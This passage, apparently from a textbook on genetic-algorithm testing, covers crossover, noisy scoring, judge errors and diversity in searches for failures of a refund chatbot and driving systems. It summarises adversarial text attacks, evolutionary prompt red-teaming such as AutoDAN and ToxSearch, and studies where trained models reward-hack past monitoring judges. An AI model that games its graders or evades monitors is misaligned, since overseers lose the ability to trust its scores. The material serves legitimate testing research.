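The comparison of 590 and 1,022 generations shows that crossover helped that genetic algorithm, but it doesn't show why. Crossover may have helped by combining useful genes from two selected parents, or just by making large random changes. Jones (1995) proposes a test to distinguish these explanations in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-based Search*. His dissertation, *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, calls it the "headless chicken" test. The tester runs the same algorithm again but replaces one parent in each crossover with a random individual. The operator still cuts and joins genes, but they no longer come from two selected parents.

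If the search does just as well with random partners, its gains came from large random changes, which Jones calls macromutation. The tester can then get the same gains without crossover, and possibly without a population. Uniform crossover with a random partner is exactly equivalent to mutation at a rate of 0.25, because each gene has a one-half chance of coming from the partner, and the partner's value differs half the time.

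The next table shows this calculation for a parent with 9 of the 12 critical settings right. It assumes uniform crossover and leaves out the mutation that normally follows.

| Second parent | Child has more settings right | Child has all 12 right |
|---|---|---|
| Nine right, no missing setting in common | 34% | 1 in 64 |
| Nine right, one missing setting in common | 31% | never |
| Nine right, two missing settings in common | 25% | never |
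| Nine right, the same three missing | 0% | never |
| Random scenario | 8% | 1 in 850 |
| None (mutation at a rate of 0.05) | 9% | 1 in 12,700 |

Real crossover works far better than crossover with a random partner when the parents lack different settings. If two scenarios reached nine independently, they would share no missing settings 38 per cent of the time and all three only once in 220 pairs. Selection removes this independence because, with tournaments of size 7, most of the population may descend from one scenario after two or three generations. Nearly every pair then lacks the same three settings (the fourth row), and a random partner would be more useful.

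The headless chicken test can therefore give different results for the same assistant, depending on tournament size and population. A tester who finds no benefit from crossover should check how similar the parents were before concluding that the problem has no building blocks.

### Where crossover provably helps

Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener gave the first proof that crossover has a large advantage on the jump function, the problem from the mutation discussion in which the score drops just before the solution. Suppose two scenarios just before the drop each lack three of the settings needed for the solution. If no missing setting is shared, the scenarios differ at six genes, and uniform crossover picks the right value at all six with probability (1/2)^6, which is the 1-in-64 entry in the table.

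Jansen and Wegener let the width of the drop grow with the logarithm of the genome's length. Mutation alone then takes time that grows faster than any polynomial in that length, while a genetic algorithm with uniform crossover takes only polynomial time. Their proof requires crossover to be very rare, on the order of one child in 60 or fewer for 20 genes and a drop of three, so that mutation has time between crossovers to spread the missing settings over different genes. Few practical searches use crossover so rarely. The search by Hyun and colleagues, for example, crosses 60 per cent of its pairs.

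Jansen and Wegener later constructed "real royal road functions", problems that a genetic algorithm solves in polynomial time but mutation-based methods solve only in exponential time. Some require single-point crossover and others require uniform crossover, so neither operator is better in general.

Dirk Sudholt's *How Crossover Speeds Up Building-Block Assembly in Genetic Algorithms* covers a much more ordinary case, in which the score is the number of correct genes. If a mutation corrects one gene and breaks another, the score stays the same, and a search without crossover gains nothing. A population can keep both the original and the mutant, and crossover can later combine the mutant's corrected gene with the original's unbroken one. Sudholt proves that crossover makes the search at least twice as fast as the fastest algorithm that uses only standard mutation, apart from terms that matter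 less as genomes get longer.

The best mutation rate also rises, from 1/L to about 1.62/L. In the refund example, which has 20 genes, the new best rate is about 0.08. The long-genome formulas give about 163 tests for mutation alone, 81 with crossover at the old mutation rate, and 71 with crossover at the new one. Flipping the genes one by one still takes only 21 tests.

Sudholt's result also depends on diversity. When scores tie, his algorithm keeps the individuals with the fewest duplicates, so two different versions can both survive. The population must not be too large either, because quick progress matters more than variety on a simple problem. Discarding duplicates is the easiest of these conditions for a tester to copy, and it means running fewer conversations.

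### Roads, traffic and test suites

Single-point crossover suits driving tests because the points along a road have a natural order. In the lane-keeping tests by Moghadam and colleagues, the genes are control points, and crossover joins the beginning of one road to the end of another. A difficult sequence of bends usually stays intact unless the cut goes through it. Most of the risk comes from the joint, which may contain an impossible bend or make the road cross itself, so the program tries several cuts. Uniform crossover would mix points from two roads in different parts of the map, often producing a zigzag.

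Crossover can also move traffic events between scenarios, but it is safer to keep a pedestrian's position, direction and speed together. If the position comes from one parent and the direction from the other, the pedestrian may walk away from the road. The event must also still meet the car under test in its new scenario, which is easier to arrange when every scenario uses the same route, as in the work of Yousefizadeh and colleagues. Even then, a braking van from one parent may block the car before it reaches the pedestrian from the other.

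Hyun and colleagues use this idea of a unit when they cross groups of text alterations. The program cuts each parent group at its own random point and exchanges the tails. In their example, parents with four and three alterations produce children with three and four. A combined alteration counts as one gene, so crossover never splits it, though mutation can still take it apart or add to it. The order of alterations in a group has no effect on the test, so single-point crossover has no special advantage here over a coin toss for each gene.

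Crossing tests that expose different faults is a problem in any encoding. Mitchell and colleagues warn that crossover between two separate good solutions can create useless hybrids. Suppose two faults in the refund assistant require opposite settings at six genes. If uniform crossover combines a scenario for each fault, the child has a 1/64 chance of triggering the first fault and a 1/64 chance of triggering the second, so on average 62 out of 64 children trigger neither. An engineer who needs one good design can accept either solution, but a tester wants both, and so has a reason to restrict mating to similar scenarios, which is the opposite of incest prevention. Parents should differ enough for crossover to produce new scenarios, but be similar enough that both are likely to lead to the same fault.

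### Exchanging words and sentences

Crossover often garbles text when it treats words as independent of each other. For example, cutting the messages "Can I return the shoes I bought last month?" and "My order arrived late and the box was damaged." after the fourth word, then joining the start of the first to the end of the second, gives "Can I return the and the box was damaged." A language model may well respond oddly to that, but few customers would write it.

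Word-by-word crossover can work when both parents are versions of the same text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot et al., 2018) uses it in an attack that replaces words. The parents have the same number of words in the same order, so the program can pick the word at each position from either parent with equal probability, a method called uniform crossover.

The attack changed the classifier's label for 97 per cent of film reviews and altered 14.7 per cent of the words on average. On a second task, in which the model classifies whether one sentence follows from another, the attack succeeded 70 per cent of the time and altered 23 per cent of the words. Twenty volunteers gave the original label to 92.3 per cent of the altered film reviews that had fooled the classifier. The classifiers were small networks that predate today's language models, so these rates are weak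 evidence about current systems.

A simpler search that improved a single text by the same kind of word replacement succeeded on only 52 per cent of the reviews, 45 points below the genetic algorithm. This result supports the genetic algorithm as a whole, but the simpler search lacked both a population and crossover, so the difference might come from either or from both together.

The word lists also mattered. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, divide such attacks into a goal, a set of permitted changes, a search method and constraints, and observe that many attacks differ in only one of these. Alzantot and colleagues chose replacements using word embeddings adjusted to separate related words with different meanings, and used a language model to check that the replacements fit the context. Because both parents drew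 on this filtered list, crossover mostly exchanged acceptable words. It could still separate words that depend on each other. If one parent changes both words of a phrase, uniform crossover splits the pair half the time.

Swapping larger units does less damage inside sentences. AutoDAN, which evolves prompts, swaps whole sentences between them at several cutting points. Each sentence remains grammatical, but the connections between sentences can break. "As your colleague promised yesterday" makes no sense if the colleague appeared only in the other parent, and a customer may claim to have bought the shoes last week in one message and last year in the next. In a conversation of several turns, the later messages were also replies to what the assistant said in the original conversation, and it may say something different in the new one.

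Feature genes, as in STELLAR and the refund example, avoid most of these problems. The language model writes the text only after crossover, so it can add the connections that a pasted sentence would lack.

### Letting a language model merge two parents

A language model can also merge two texts directly. *MEMETRON* (Nguyen and Tulabandhula, 2025) does this to improve answers rather than to find failures, but a tester could use the same search design. The program uses tournaments of size 2 to pick two parent answers to the same question, then gives both to the language model. It instructs the model to look for errors in both, combine compatible ideas, and keep the more accurate content where the answers can't be reconciled. For each pair, the program generates several merged versions and keeps the one with the highest score. The next generation consists of the best answers from the entire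 run so far.

The merged text is usually coherent, which solves the worst problem of cutting and pasting, but it is much harder to tell what the child inherited. The instruction is to write an answer better than either parent, and a capable model might do that using only one parent or neither. A higher score therefore doesn't show that combining two texts helped. The same uncertainty applies to *ToxSearch*, which also merges prompts with a language model.

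Jones's test is easy to apply when a model combines two parent texts. The tester replaces one parent with a randomly chosen text and keeps the instruction the same. In another version, the tester gives the model only the better parent and asks it to improve that text. If both versions do as well as ordinary crossover, the gains come from the model's rewriting and the second parent is unnecessary.

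Drawing several versions of each child also takes many conversations when every score requires one. With four versions per child, a generation of 50 takes 200 conversations. After the first random generation, the limit of 1,000 conversations allows fewer than five rounds of breeding instead of 19. A tester could draw the versions, pick one with a quick check for coherence, and run only that one against the assistant.

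### Measuring what crossover adds

Testing whether crossover helps requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. The four algorithms that Hyun and colleagues compared all beat random search, but they all used crossover, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage came from recombining tests. *ToxSearch* counts how often each operator's children reach the elite. This count can understate an operator's contribution, because an operator may produce few top scorers itself but still supply variety that other operators later turn into failures.

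A useful ablation compares the full algorithm, the same algorithm with mutation only, and the headless chicken version, using the same number of conversations for each. The mutation rate should be tuned separately for the mutation-only version, since Sudholt's result implies that a rate chosen for use with crossover is too high without it.

The number of repetitions is the main obstacle. Suppose one version finds the fault in 70 per cent of runs and another in 50 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the tester needs about 90 runs of each. At 1,000 conversations per run, that comes to 270,000 conversations for the three versions, far more than the search itself would use.

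The log of an ordinary run can give a first indication of whether crossover helps, with less computation than an ablation. For every crossover, the program can record how many genes differed between the parents and whether the child scored higher than both. If most pairs of parents differ in only one or two genes by the fifth generation, crossover has almost nothing left to combine, and the tester should reduce the tournament size or enlarge the population before running an ablation.

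## What goes wrong when the score is noisy or can be fooled?

So far we have assumed that the refund assistant responds the same way each time it is given the same scenario, and that the judge scores the response correctly. Without those assumptions, a high score can come from a real fault in the assistant, a fluke, or a mistake by the judge. Selection uses only the score, so it copies the test in all three cases.

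### Three sources of error

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the assistant may promise a forbidden refund in one conversation and decline it in the next. This variation is part of the behaviour being tested. A scenario that leads to the promise in 20 per cent of conversations exposes a real fault, and the tester needs to know that failure rate.

Simulators also add variation. The same driving scenario with the same car may play out differently because the simulator's parallel processes finish in a different order. The third source is the judge, which may grade the same transcript differently on two occasions, make the same mistake every time, or change during the search because the provider updates the underlying model.

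*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) studies one system for each of the first two kinds of variation. The lift simulator is deterministic, but the program that assigns lifts to passengers is itself a genetic algorithm, and its assignments vary from run to run. With the wheeled robot, most of the variation comes from the simulator and from delays in the software that passes messages between components.

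A small experiment can separate the judge's noise from the assistant's. If the tester has the judge grade one saved transcript five times, any spread in the grades comes from the judge. Running the scenario five times and grading each transcript once shows the combined variation of assistant and judge. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages between a driving system's modules and replays them to the planning module alone. The replays reproduced the same 658 collisions deterministically and took 44 to 78 per cent less time than the full simulations. They show that the planner fails on those inputs, but not how often those inputs would occur.

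Repeating a test averages out random variation from any source. It does nothing about a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### How selection inflates a score

Suppose the tester spends the budget of 1,000 conversations on 200 scenarios, running each five times, and every scenario has a true failure rate of 20 per cent. A given scenario fails at least four times out of five with probability

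5 × 0.2^4 × 0.8 + 0.2^5 ≈ 0.0067,

and the chance that at least one of the 200 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0067)^200 ≈ 0.74.

About three times out of four, the search will therefore report a failure rate of 80 per cent or more for a scenario whose true rate is 20 per cent. On average, 12 of the 200 scenarios will show a rate of at least 60 per cent. The error comes from picking the highest of 200 measurements, each of which is unbiased by itself.

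Elitism can then preserve the error by copying the lucky scenario into the next generation with its old score of 80 per cent. To beat that score, a new scenario has to cause a failure in all five runs. A scenario with a true failure rate of 50 per cent does that only 3 per cent of the time, so the search will probably rank a much better test below the lucky one. A stopping rule that ends the search when scores stop improving will also count the lucky score as progress.

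The remedy is to re-test elites in every generation. Five fresh conversations with the lucky scenario produce one failure on average. Pooled with the original five, they lower its score to about 50 per cent, and two further rounds lower it to about 40 and then 35. This is accurate enough for the search, because better scenarios can now overtake it. The final report should leave out the original five runs, since the search selected the scenario for its failures in those runs.

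Re-testing is just as necessary when a good scenario does exist. Suppose one of the 200 scenarios has a true failure rate of 80 per cent and the other 199 have a rate of 20 per cent. The good one fails at least four times out of five with probability 0.74, but on average 1.3 of the others do too, so a scenario with such a score is more likely to be an ordinary one. Twenty fresh conversations for each scenario that scores this high are enough to tell them apart, because an ordinary scenario fails ten or more of them only about once in 400 attempts, while the good one almost always does. This adds about 40 conversations to the original 1,000.

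### What noise does to a tournament

Noise also slows the search down. Miller and Goldberg modelled this for tournament selection. If the true scores in the population have standard deviation σ_F and the measurement error has standard deviation σ_N, the parents' average true score exceeds the population's average by

I × σ_F² / √(σ_F² + σ_N²).

Here I is how far the best of k random draws is above the mean, on average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for a tournament of size 2 and 1.35 for size 7. Without noise, the gain is I × σ_F. Across a wide range of tournament sizes and noise levels, the model accurately predicted how fast a genetic algorithm converged on a problem where the score is the number of ones in a string of bits.

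The refund example's 0-to-12 judge counts correct settings in much the same way, and σ_F is 1.73 points in the first generation. The table shows what happens if the judge's grades also vary at random with a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Tournament size | Gain with exact scores | Gain with one noisy run | Gain with the average of four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 1.11 |
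| 4 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| 7 | 2.34 | 1.17 | 1.77 |

This much noise halves the gain at every tournament size. A tester could use larger tournaments to compensate, but the population would then lose as much variety in each round as it would with exact scores at that size, while making half the progress. The effect also grows as the search goes on, because the scenarios become more alike while the noise in the judge's scores stays the same. Once σ_F has fallen to 0.5, the same noise removes 84 per cent of the gain.

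Running each test four times halves the standard deviation of the noise. With tournaments of size 2, this raises the gain per generation by about half, from 0.49 to 0.74. But each generation then needs four times as many conversations, so the same total allows four rounds of breeding instead of 19. In this formula, progress per conversation always falls as the number of repeats rises, however large the noise. Repeats make more sense when a test takes a lot of work to create and little to run.

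The formula describes averages in a large population, but a small one can lose a good setting by chance. In *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*, Goldberg, Deb and Clark calculate how large a population must be to avoid this. They point out that much of the noise comes from the genes themselves. A scenario with gene 7 set correctly may still score badly because other genes are wrong, which obscures the benefit of gene 7. In the refund example, the other 11 critical genes contribute a variance of 2.75, and the erratic judge adds 9. The total is about 4.3 times the variance from the genes alone, so detecting one gene's benefit equally reliably takes a population about four times as large. The same conversations could be used for extra repeats instead, but extra individuals also bring new gene values.

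It therefore makes sense to run most scenarios once and keep the repeats for elites and for failures that will go into the report.

### Driving simulators that do not repeat themselves

Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a simulator gives different verdicts on the same test. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator and driving system, and 100 for a slower fifth. They ran every test ten times, with fixed random seeds where the simulators allowed it. A test is "hard flaky" if it passes in some runs and fails in others. The table gives the rate for the worst-affected requirement in each combination.

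| Simulator and driving system | Hard flaky tests |
|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (separate modules) | 6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (one neural network) | 40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, junction with traffic | 74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver, empty single-lane road | 1% |

The last two rows use the same simulator and driver, so most of the difference must come from the richer scenes and the additional requirements, such as keeping a distance from other cars. Repeatability is therefore much less of a concern when testing lane-keeping on an empty road than when testing behaviour in traffic.

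Amini and colleagues concluded that random search performs far better when it runs each test ten times and keeps the worst result than when it runs each test once. But the repeated runs use ten times as many simulations, and keeping the worst of ten results introduces the selection effect described above. A test with a true failure rate of 20 per cent fails at least once in ten runs 89 per cent of the time. With Pylot, running 1,000 tests once each revealed 19 violations of the safe distance from other cars, while running 1,000 tests ten times each revealed 66. At the first rate, using the same 10,000 simulations to run different tests once each would reveal about 190.

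The figures for CARLA's built-in driver are hard to reconcile. On the same requirement, the ten-run search found 645 failing tests and the single-run search found none. A test that passes in one run and fails in another must be hard flaky, yet only 66 of the 1,000 tests in the first experiment were hard flaky on that requirement.

Amini and colleagues note that earlier methods either discarded flaky tests or restricted what a scenario could vary. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests, and the simulator broke the laws of physics in only one, where the streets vanished from under the car. In the others, the driving system behaved erratically or small differences in traffic changed the outcome. Discarding those tests would have meant missing possible faults.

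More recently, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found the same problem in CARLA. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, they ran 220 published scenarios ten times each, and the number of violations varied in 43.6 per cent of them. This count would also include a scenario whose verdict never changed, such as one with a single collision in some runs and two in others. In a simpler simulator, MetaDrive, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios varied, though with a different driving system. In 217 of the CARLA scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how the simulator sets up a scene. Such differences can grow quickly. In one scenario, a car cutting in from the right sometimes ended up ahead of the tested car, causing a severe collision, and sometimes behind it, causing a lighter one from which the tested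 car recovered.

**Searching in two simulators at once.** A failure can also be repeatable and still result from one simulator's physics. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, address this with MultiSim, a genetic algorithm that tests every road in two simulators. Its fitness combines the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre in each simulator, the disagreement between the two simulators, and the road's distance from earlier roads. They tested three lane-keeping systems with a population of 20 and up to six hours per run. They then re-ran a sample of the failures five times in a third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time.

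On average, 70 per cent of the failures MultiSim found were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches in two simulators separately and then cross-checks the results, and 47 per cent for search in one simulator. The check was stricter for the single-simulator searches, because their failures had to recur five times in each of two simulators that the search had not used. A road that causes a failure in 95 per cent of runs in every simulator would cause five failures in a row with probability 0.77, and ten in a row with probability 0.60.

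Results depended on the choice of simulators more than the averages show. When BeamNG and Donkey were paired, 99 per cent of failures were valid on one driving system and 98 per cent on another, but 25 per cent on the third. A tester can't know in advance which pair will suit a new system. On the first driving system, searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair but many more invalid ones, so the second simulator mainly saved the work of filtering those out.

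**Shrinking the failing test.** Once the search has found a failure, Valle and colleagues use delta debugging, which removes parts of the test for as long as the failure still occurs. One of their lift tests simulates a whole day with thousands of passenger arrivals, of which only a few may matter. Classical delta debugging runs each shortened test once, which is unreliable if the same test can fail on one run and pass on the next. With a failure rate of 20 per cent, a test will pass 80 per cent of the time after an irrelevant feature is removed, and the tester will wrongly keep that feature. Ten runs reduce the chance of this mistake to 11 per cent, but checking each of the refund example's 20 features this way takes 200 conversations.

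The basic algorithm for shortening a failing test runs every shortened test repeatedly and compares the failures statistically. Two faster versions try several reductions before running the repeats, and one of these also looks for calm moments in the simulation from which to start the shortened test. Besides saving debugging time, shortening often made the failure more reproducible than in the original test, because it removed events that added randomness without contributing to the failure. The tester still has to measure the improved rate on fresh runs, because a procedure that keeps a shortened test when the failure recurs also favours tests in which it recurred by chance.

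### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

A search for failures rewards whatever the judge flags as a failure, so it also collects the judge's false alarms. Suppose the judge wrongly flags only 1 per cent of harmless conversations, at random, and 1 scenario in 4,096 triggers the real fault. Among 1,000 random conversations there will be about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.24 real failures. Only about 2 per cent of the flagged conversations would then be real failures.

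Re-testing removes most of these random errors but none of the systematic ones. Suppose the judge mistakes a full quotation of the refund policy for a promise, and the assistant quotes the policy whenever three features have certain settings. One scenario in eight has those settings, so scenarios that trigger the judge's error are 512 times as common as those that trigger the assistant's. Selection will fill the population with these scenarios within a few generations, and they will score high again in every new conversation.

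Some of the best measurements of this effect come from reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give high-scoring answers. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a language model learned to write programs while a judge checked for reward hacks, meaning programs that earn the score without solving the task. With the judge in place, the share of reward hacks followed by an explanation rose from 5 to 29 per cent, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5 to 21 per cent. The judge did slightly worse on hacks with these features, though the correlations were weak. Simulated judges with artificial errors also produced better training results than real judges of similar accuracy. Accuracy measured before a search can therefore overstate how well a judge performs during it.

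In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), training exploited a judge built for the experiment after about 300 rewarded mistakes, roughly one per training step. A genetic algorithm probably needs far fewer, because a single high-scoring test can become an elite and leave several children in the next generation.

Judges can also make mistakes in the system's favour. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that some judges accepted answers with no content as correct up to 80 per cent of the time, even though they had a reference answer. In a search for failures, such a judge gives low fitness to tests on which the system produced nothing useful, so selection removes them.

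Judges do much better on tasks with clear rules. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking in programming tasks, GPT-5 raised one false alarm on the unambiguous problems and caught every hack the researchers knew of. Errors by several judges clustered on one ambiguous problem that had a faulty test case. The paper acknowledges that programming contests are easier to judge than large software projects. Nobody was optimising tests to mislead the judge, either. Still, the result suggests that a tester should write down exactly what counts as a forbidden promise before looking for a better judge.

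### Re-testing, second judges and human review

Fresh runs should come first because they remove lucky results, which regrading the same transcripts cannot do. If the judge may have changed, the tester can have the current version regrade the saved transcripts without running new conversations. Grading a fixed set of reference transcripts once per generation will reveal such a change. Without regrading, if an update lowers every grade by a point, elites with old grades can beat children that are actually better.

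A second judge helps more the less its mistakes overlap with the first judge's. If the second judge wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless conversations and its errors are independent of the first's, an average of 0.5 of the ten false alarms above will remain. If it repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, at least five will remain. Requiring both judges to agree also loses real failures. If each independently catches 90 per cent of them, both will flag 81 per cent.

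The fitness score must also exclude the second judge's score, because otherwise the search will select for conversations that mislead both judges. Using the second judge only on flagged conversations keeps it separate and adds little computation.

Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, shows how hard it is to tell whether judges are independent. The system mutates 45 starting prompts until a small language model fails, three judges vote on each failure, and a fourth model settles split votes. It confirmed a failure for every prompt. Pairs of judges agreed 80 to 87 per cent of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was between −0.05 and −0.11. Kappa is

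(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two judges that vote "fail" 97 and 90 per cent of the time will agree on about 87 per cent of cases by chance, which is the level of agreement the study observed. (These percentages match the pilot of 30 prompts. The vote counts for all 45 imply agreement of 87 to 91 per cent, with kappa still close to zero.) With so few "pass" votes, the data can't show how often the panel would flag a good answer. The breakdown by task is more informative, since the panel never split on reasoning tasks but split on a third of the instruction-following ones.

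The panel's four models were also not fully independent. One of the three judges also wrote most of the attacks, and the model that settled split votes took over writing attacks when the first attacker failed. Khandelwal wrote the definitions of correct behaviour and no other person checked them, so an error in them could affect every judge.

People are the best check on mistakes that several models share, and a search usually produces few enough serious candidates for someone to read them all. Reviewers who know that every transcript comes from a search for failures may expect to find one, so the tester can mix in unlabelled ordinary conversations. If there are too many flagged failures to read, the tester can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share of false alarms. If a reviewer finds none in a sample of 30, the true share could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

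Reading flagged conversations can't reveal failures that the judge missed, and sampling unflagged ones is very unlikely to turn up a fault that occurs once in 4,096 scenarios. To estimate how much the judge misses, a tester can write a few dozen transcripts that each contain a forbidden promise, some of them subtle, and count how many the judge catches. It is best to do this before the search begins, because the search uses the judge's scores to select scenarios and can't move towards failures that the judge doesn't recognise.

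## How can the search find different failures and not one failure many times?

A search that has found a failure usually keeps finding the same one. In the refund example, 256 scenarios trigger the same fault. Suppose the search reaches one of them with five generations left and its descendants fill the population. At the usual mutation rate, a child keeps all 12 critical settings with probability 0.95^12 = 0.54, so about 27 of the 50 conversations in each generation end in the forbidden promise. Over five generations, this one fault adds about 135 failing conversations to the log.

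The algorithm has found high scores, as the tester asked. But the company learns nothing new from 134 of those conversations, and the search could have used them to look for a second fault.

### Many failures in a small area

Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, measured this effect on an industrial system that parks a car without a driver. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian hidden from the car walks into its path. Each test sets the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. They used NSGA-II, the Pareto method described earlier, to search for tests in which the car came close to the pedestrian while moving fast.

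With 2,000 simulations and the loosest definition of a failure, one run of NSGA-II found 429 failures and one run of random search found 89. The failures NSGA-II found were in a few clumps, while those from random search were spread over most of the area where failures occur.

To put a number on this, Sorokin and colleagues first ran 15,625 tests on a regular grid, with 25 values for each setting. The 558 grid tests that failed served as a map of the failures. Their measure, Coverage Inverted Distance, is the average distance from a failure on the map to the nearest failure the search found:

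coverage distance = (sum over all failures on the map of the distance to the nearest failure found) / (number of failures on the map).

A lower value means better coverage. The table gives averages over ten runs for the parking system. In the particle swarm method, candidates move through the search space towards the best positions found so far.

| Definition of failure | Share of grid tests that fail | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with novelty score | Particle swarm | Random search |
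|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| Medium | 0.6% | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 | 0.171 |
| Strict | 0.4% | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 | 0.272 |

They repeated the experiment on a classifier of handwritten digits, again with three definitions of failure. Across both systems, random search covered the failures significantly better than NSGA-II or the particle swarm in 11 of 12 comparisons. The difference was not significant in the twelfth, which compared random search with NSGA-II on the parking system under the strict definition of failure.

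The choice of measure can change which search looks more diverse. A common alternative to coverage distance is the average distance between failures, which can reward clumps. Suppose a test has one setting between 0 and 1, and every value fails. One search finds five failures at 0 and five at 1, and another finds ten spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The average distance between failures is 0.56 for the two clumps and 0.41 for the even spread, so the clumps look more diverse. Coverage distance, where lower is better, ranks them correctly, at 0.25 for the clumps and 0.03 for the even spread. Two earlier comparisons that Sorokin and colleagues cite reached different conclusions about whether genetic or random search finds more diverse driving tests, and they used different measures.

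Coverage distance has a serious practical drawback, because it requires a map of the failures before anyone can judge the search. The grid for the parking system took 43 hours according to one part of the paper and 87 according to another. With six settings instead of three, the same grid would need 244 million tests. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for comparing algorithms on small problems, not for everyday testing.

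They also argue that Pareto optimisation itself causes poor coverage. With two scores, the best trade-offs (the Pareto front) form a curve, which can't cover the area that failures usually fill. With m scores, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions, while the failures usually have m. This applies even more strongly to a single score, whose optimum is usually one point.

The argument is about where a search ends up, but the experimental results include every failure found along the way. They show that NSGA-II also spends most of its tests near the front long before the run ends. This doesn't mean random search is better in general, because NSGA-II found its first failure sooner, after 3.4 iterations on average under the strict definition, compared with 10 for random search. Random search can also cover only failures that it hits fairly often. At least 1 test in 250 failed in the parking system,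 and about 1 in 5 with the digits. In the refund example, where the rate is 1 in 4,096, a thousand random conversations will probably find no failure.

### Penalising crowds and rewarding novelty

Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in 1987, lowers the score of tests that have many close neighbours. The tester chooses a distance σ within which two tests count as similar. The program then divides each test's score by a crowding total:

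shared score = score / sum of (1 − d/σ),

where the sum runs over every test at a distance d smaller than σ, including the test itself at distance 0. Forty nearly identical scenarios that each score 12 end up with shared scores of about 12/40 = 0.3. Ten scenarios near a different fault that score 9 get 9/10 = 0.9, so selection now favours the smaller group. Under fitness-proportional selection, the two groups settle at about 29 and 21 members, where their shared scores are equal. Tournaments are a poor match for sharing, since whichever group is slightly ahead wins almost every contest, and the population may then swing back and forth between the two.

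The calculation needs no extra conversations, but the tester has to choose σ. Suppose the second fault requires the opposite settings at six of the 12 critical genes and the same settings at the rest. Two scenarios for the same fault can differ only at the eight irrelevant genes, and on average they differ at four of them. Two scenarios for different faults always differ at six or more genes. If the tester sets σ to six, so that scenarios count as similar when they differ at fewer than six genes, 14 per cent of the pairs that share a fault still count as dissimilar. That would be a good result, but the tester can't know beforehand that six is the right number.

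Crowding avoids the need for a threshold by changing which individuals compete. In the version known as deterministic crowding, which Samir Mahfoud developed in the 1990s, the program works as follows:

1. It pairs all the individuals at random and creates two children from each pair by crossover and mutation.
2. It matches each child with the parent it resembles more.
3. The child takes that parent's place if it scores higher, and otherwise the parent stays.

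A child close to the first fault can therefore replace only a parent close to that fault, however high the child scores. The second group survives because nothing from the first group competes with it directly. This slows the search somewhat, because a strong test can no longer spread quickly through the population and groups that never lead to a failure also survive.

Novelty search, introduced by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, drops the fitness score and rewards each test for its distance from those already in an archive. If that distance is measured between genomes, the search only spreads its tests more evenly than random search does. In the refund example, a perfectly even spread would raise the chance of finding the fault from 0.22 to at most 0.24. Measuring distance between the assistant's responses is more useful, because any scenario that makes the assistant do something new becomes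 a parent, regardless of the judge's score. The search can then reach failures that a deceptive score would steer it away from. The drawback is that an assistant can behave well in countless new ways, so the search may spend many tests on harmless behavior.

Most testers therefore combine novelty with a failure score. The third column of results in the table above shows one such combination, which Sorokin and colleagues adapted from DeepJanus, a tool that searches for the boundary between passing and failing inputs. They gave NSGA-II an additional score for distance from an archive of earlier tests, and replaced the most dominated individuals with random ones in each generation. A test entered the archive only if it was far enough from those already in it. On average, these changes cut random search's lead in coverage over NSGA-II by about half. Random search was still significantly better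 under four of the six definitions of failure, with no significant difference under the other two.

### Dividing prompts into species

A program can also sort the population into groups of similar individuals, called species, and choose parents within each group. NEAT, a 2002 method for evolving neural networks, made this approach well known. In NEAT, individuals compete mainly within their own species, so a new design has time to improve before it competes with the best designs from other species.

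ToxSearch-S applies the idea to prompts. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared five runs with species and five without. The highest toxicity score was about 0.73 with species and 0.47 without, and the median among the ten highest-scoring prompts was 0.66 with species and 0.45 without. The runs with species also covered more topics. The 95th percentile was 0.30 with species and 0.31 without, so scores hardly differed below the very top. Both versions ran for 50 generations, but they may not have run the same number of tests.

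Their follow-up, *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, used a stricter design and reached a more cautious conclusion. Each configuration had ten runs. Every run started from the same 50 prompts and scored 2,000 distinct prompts. Llama 3.1 8B both wrote and answered the prompts, and OpenAI's moderation tool scored each answer from 0 to 1 for illicit content.

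The experiment tested two measures of similarity, each with the same two ways of forming groups. The first measure compares embeddings, which place texts with related meanings close together. The second uses a small model trained on logical inference and treats two prompts as similar if each appears to imply the other.

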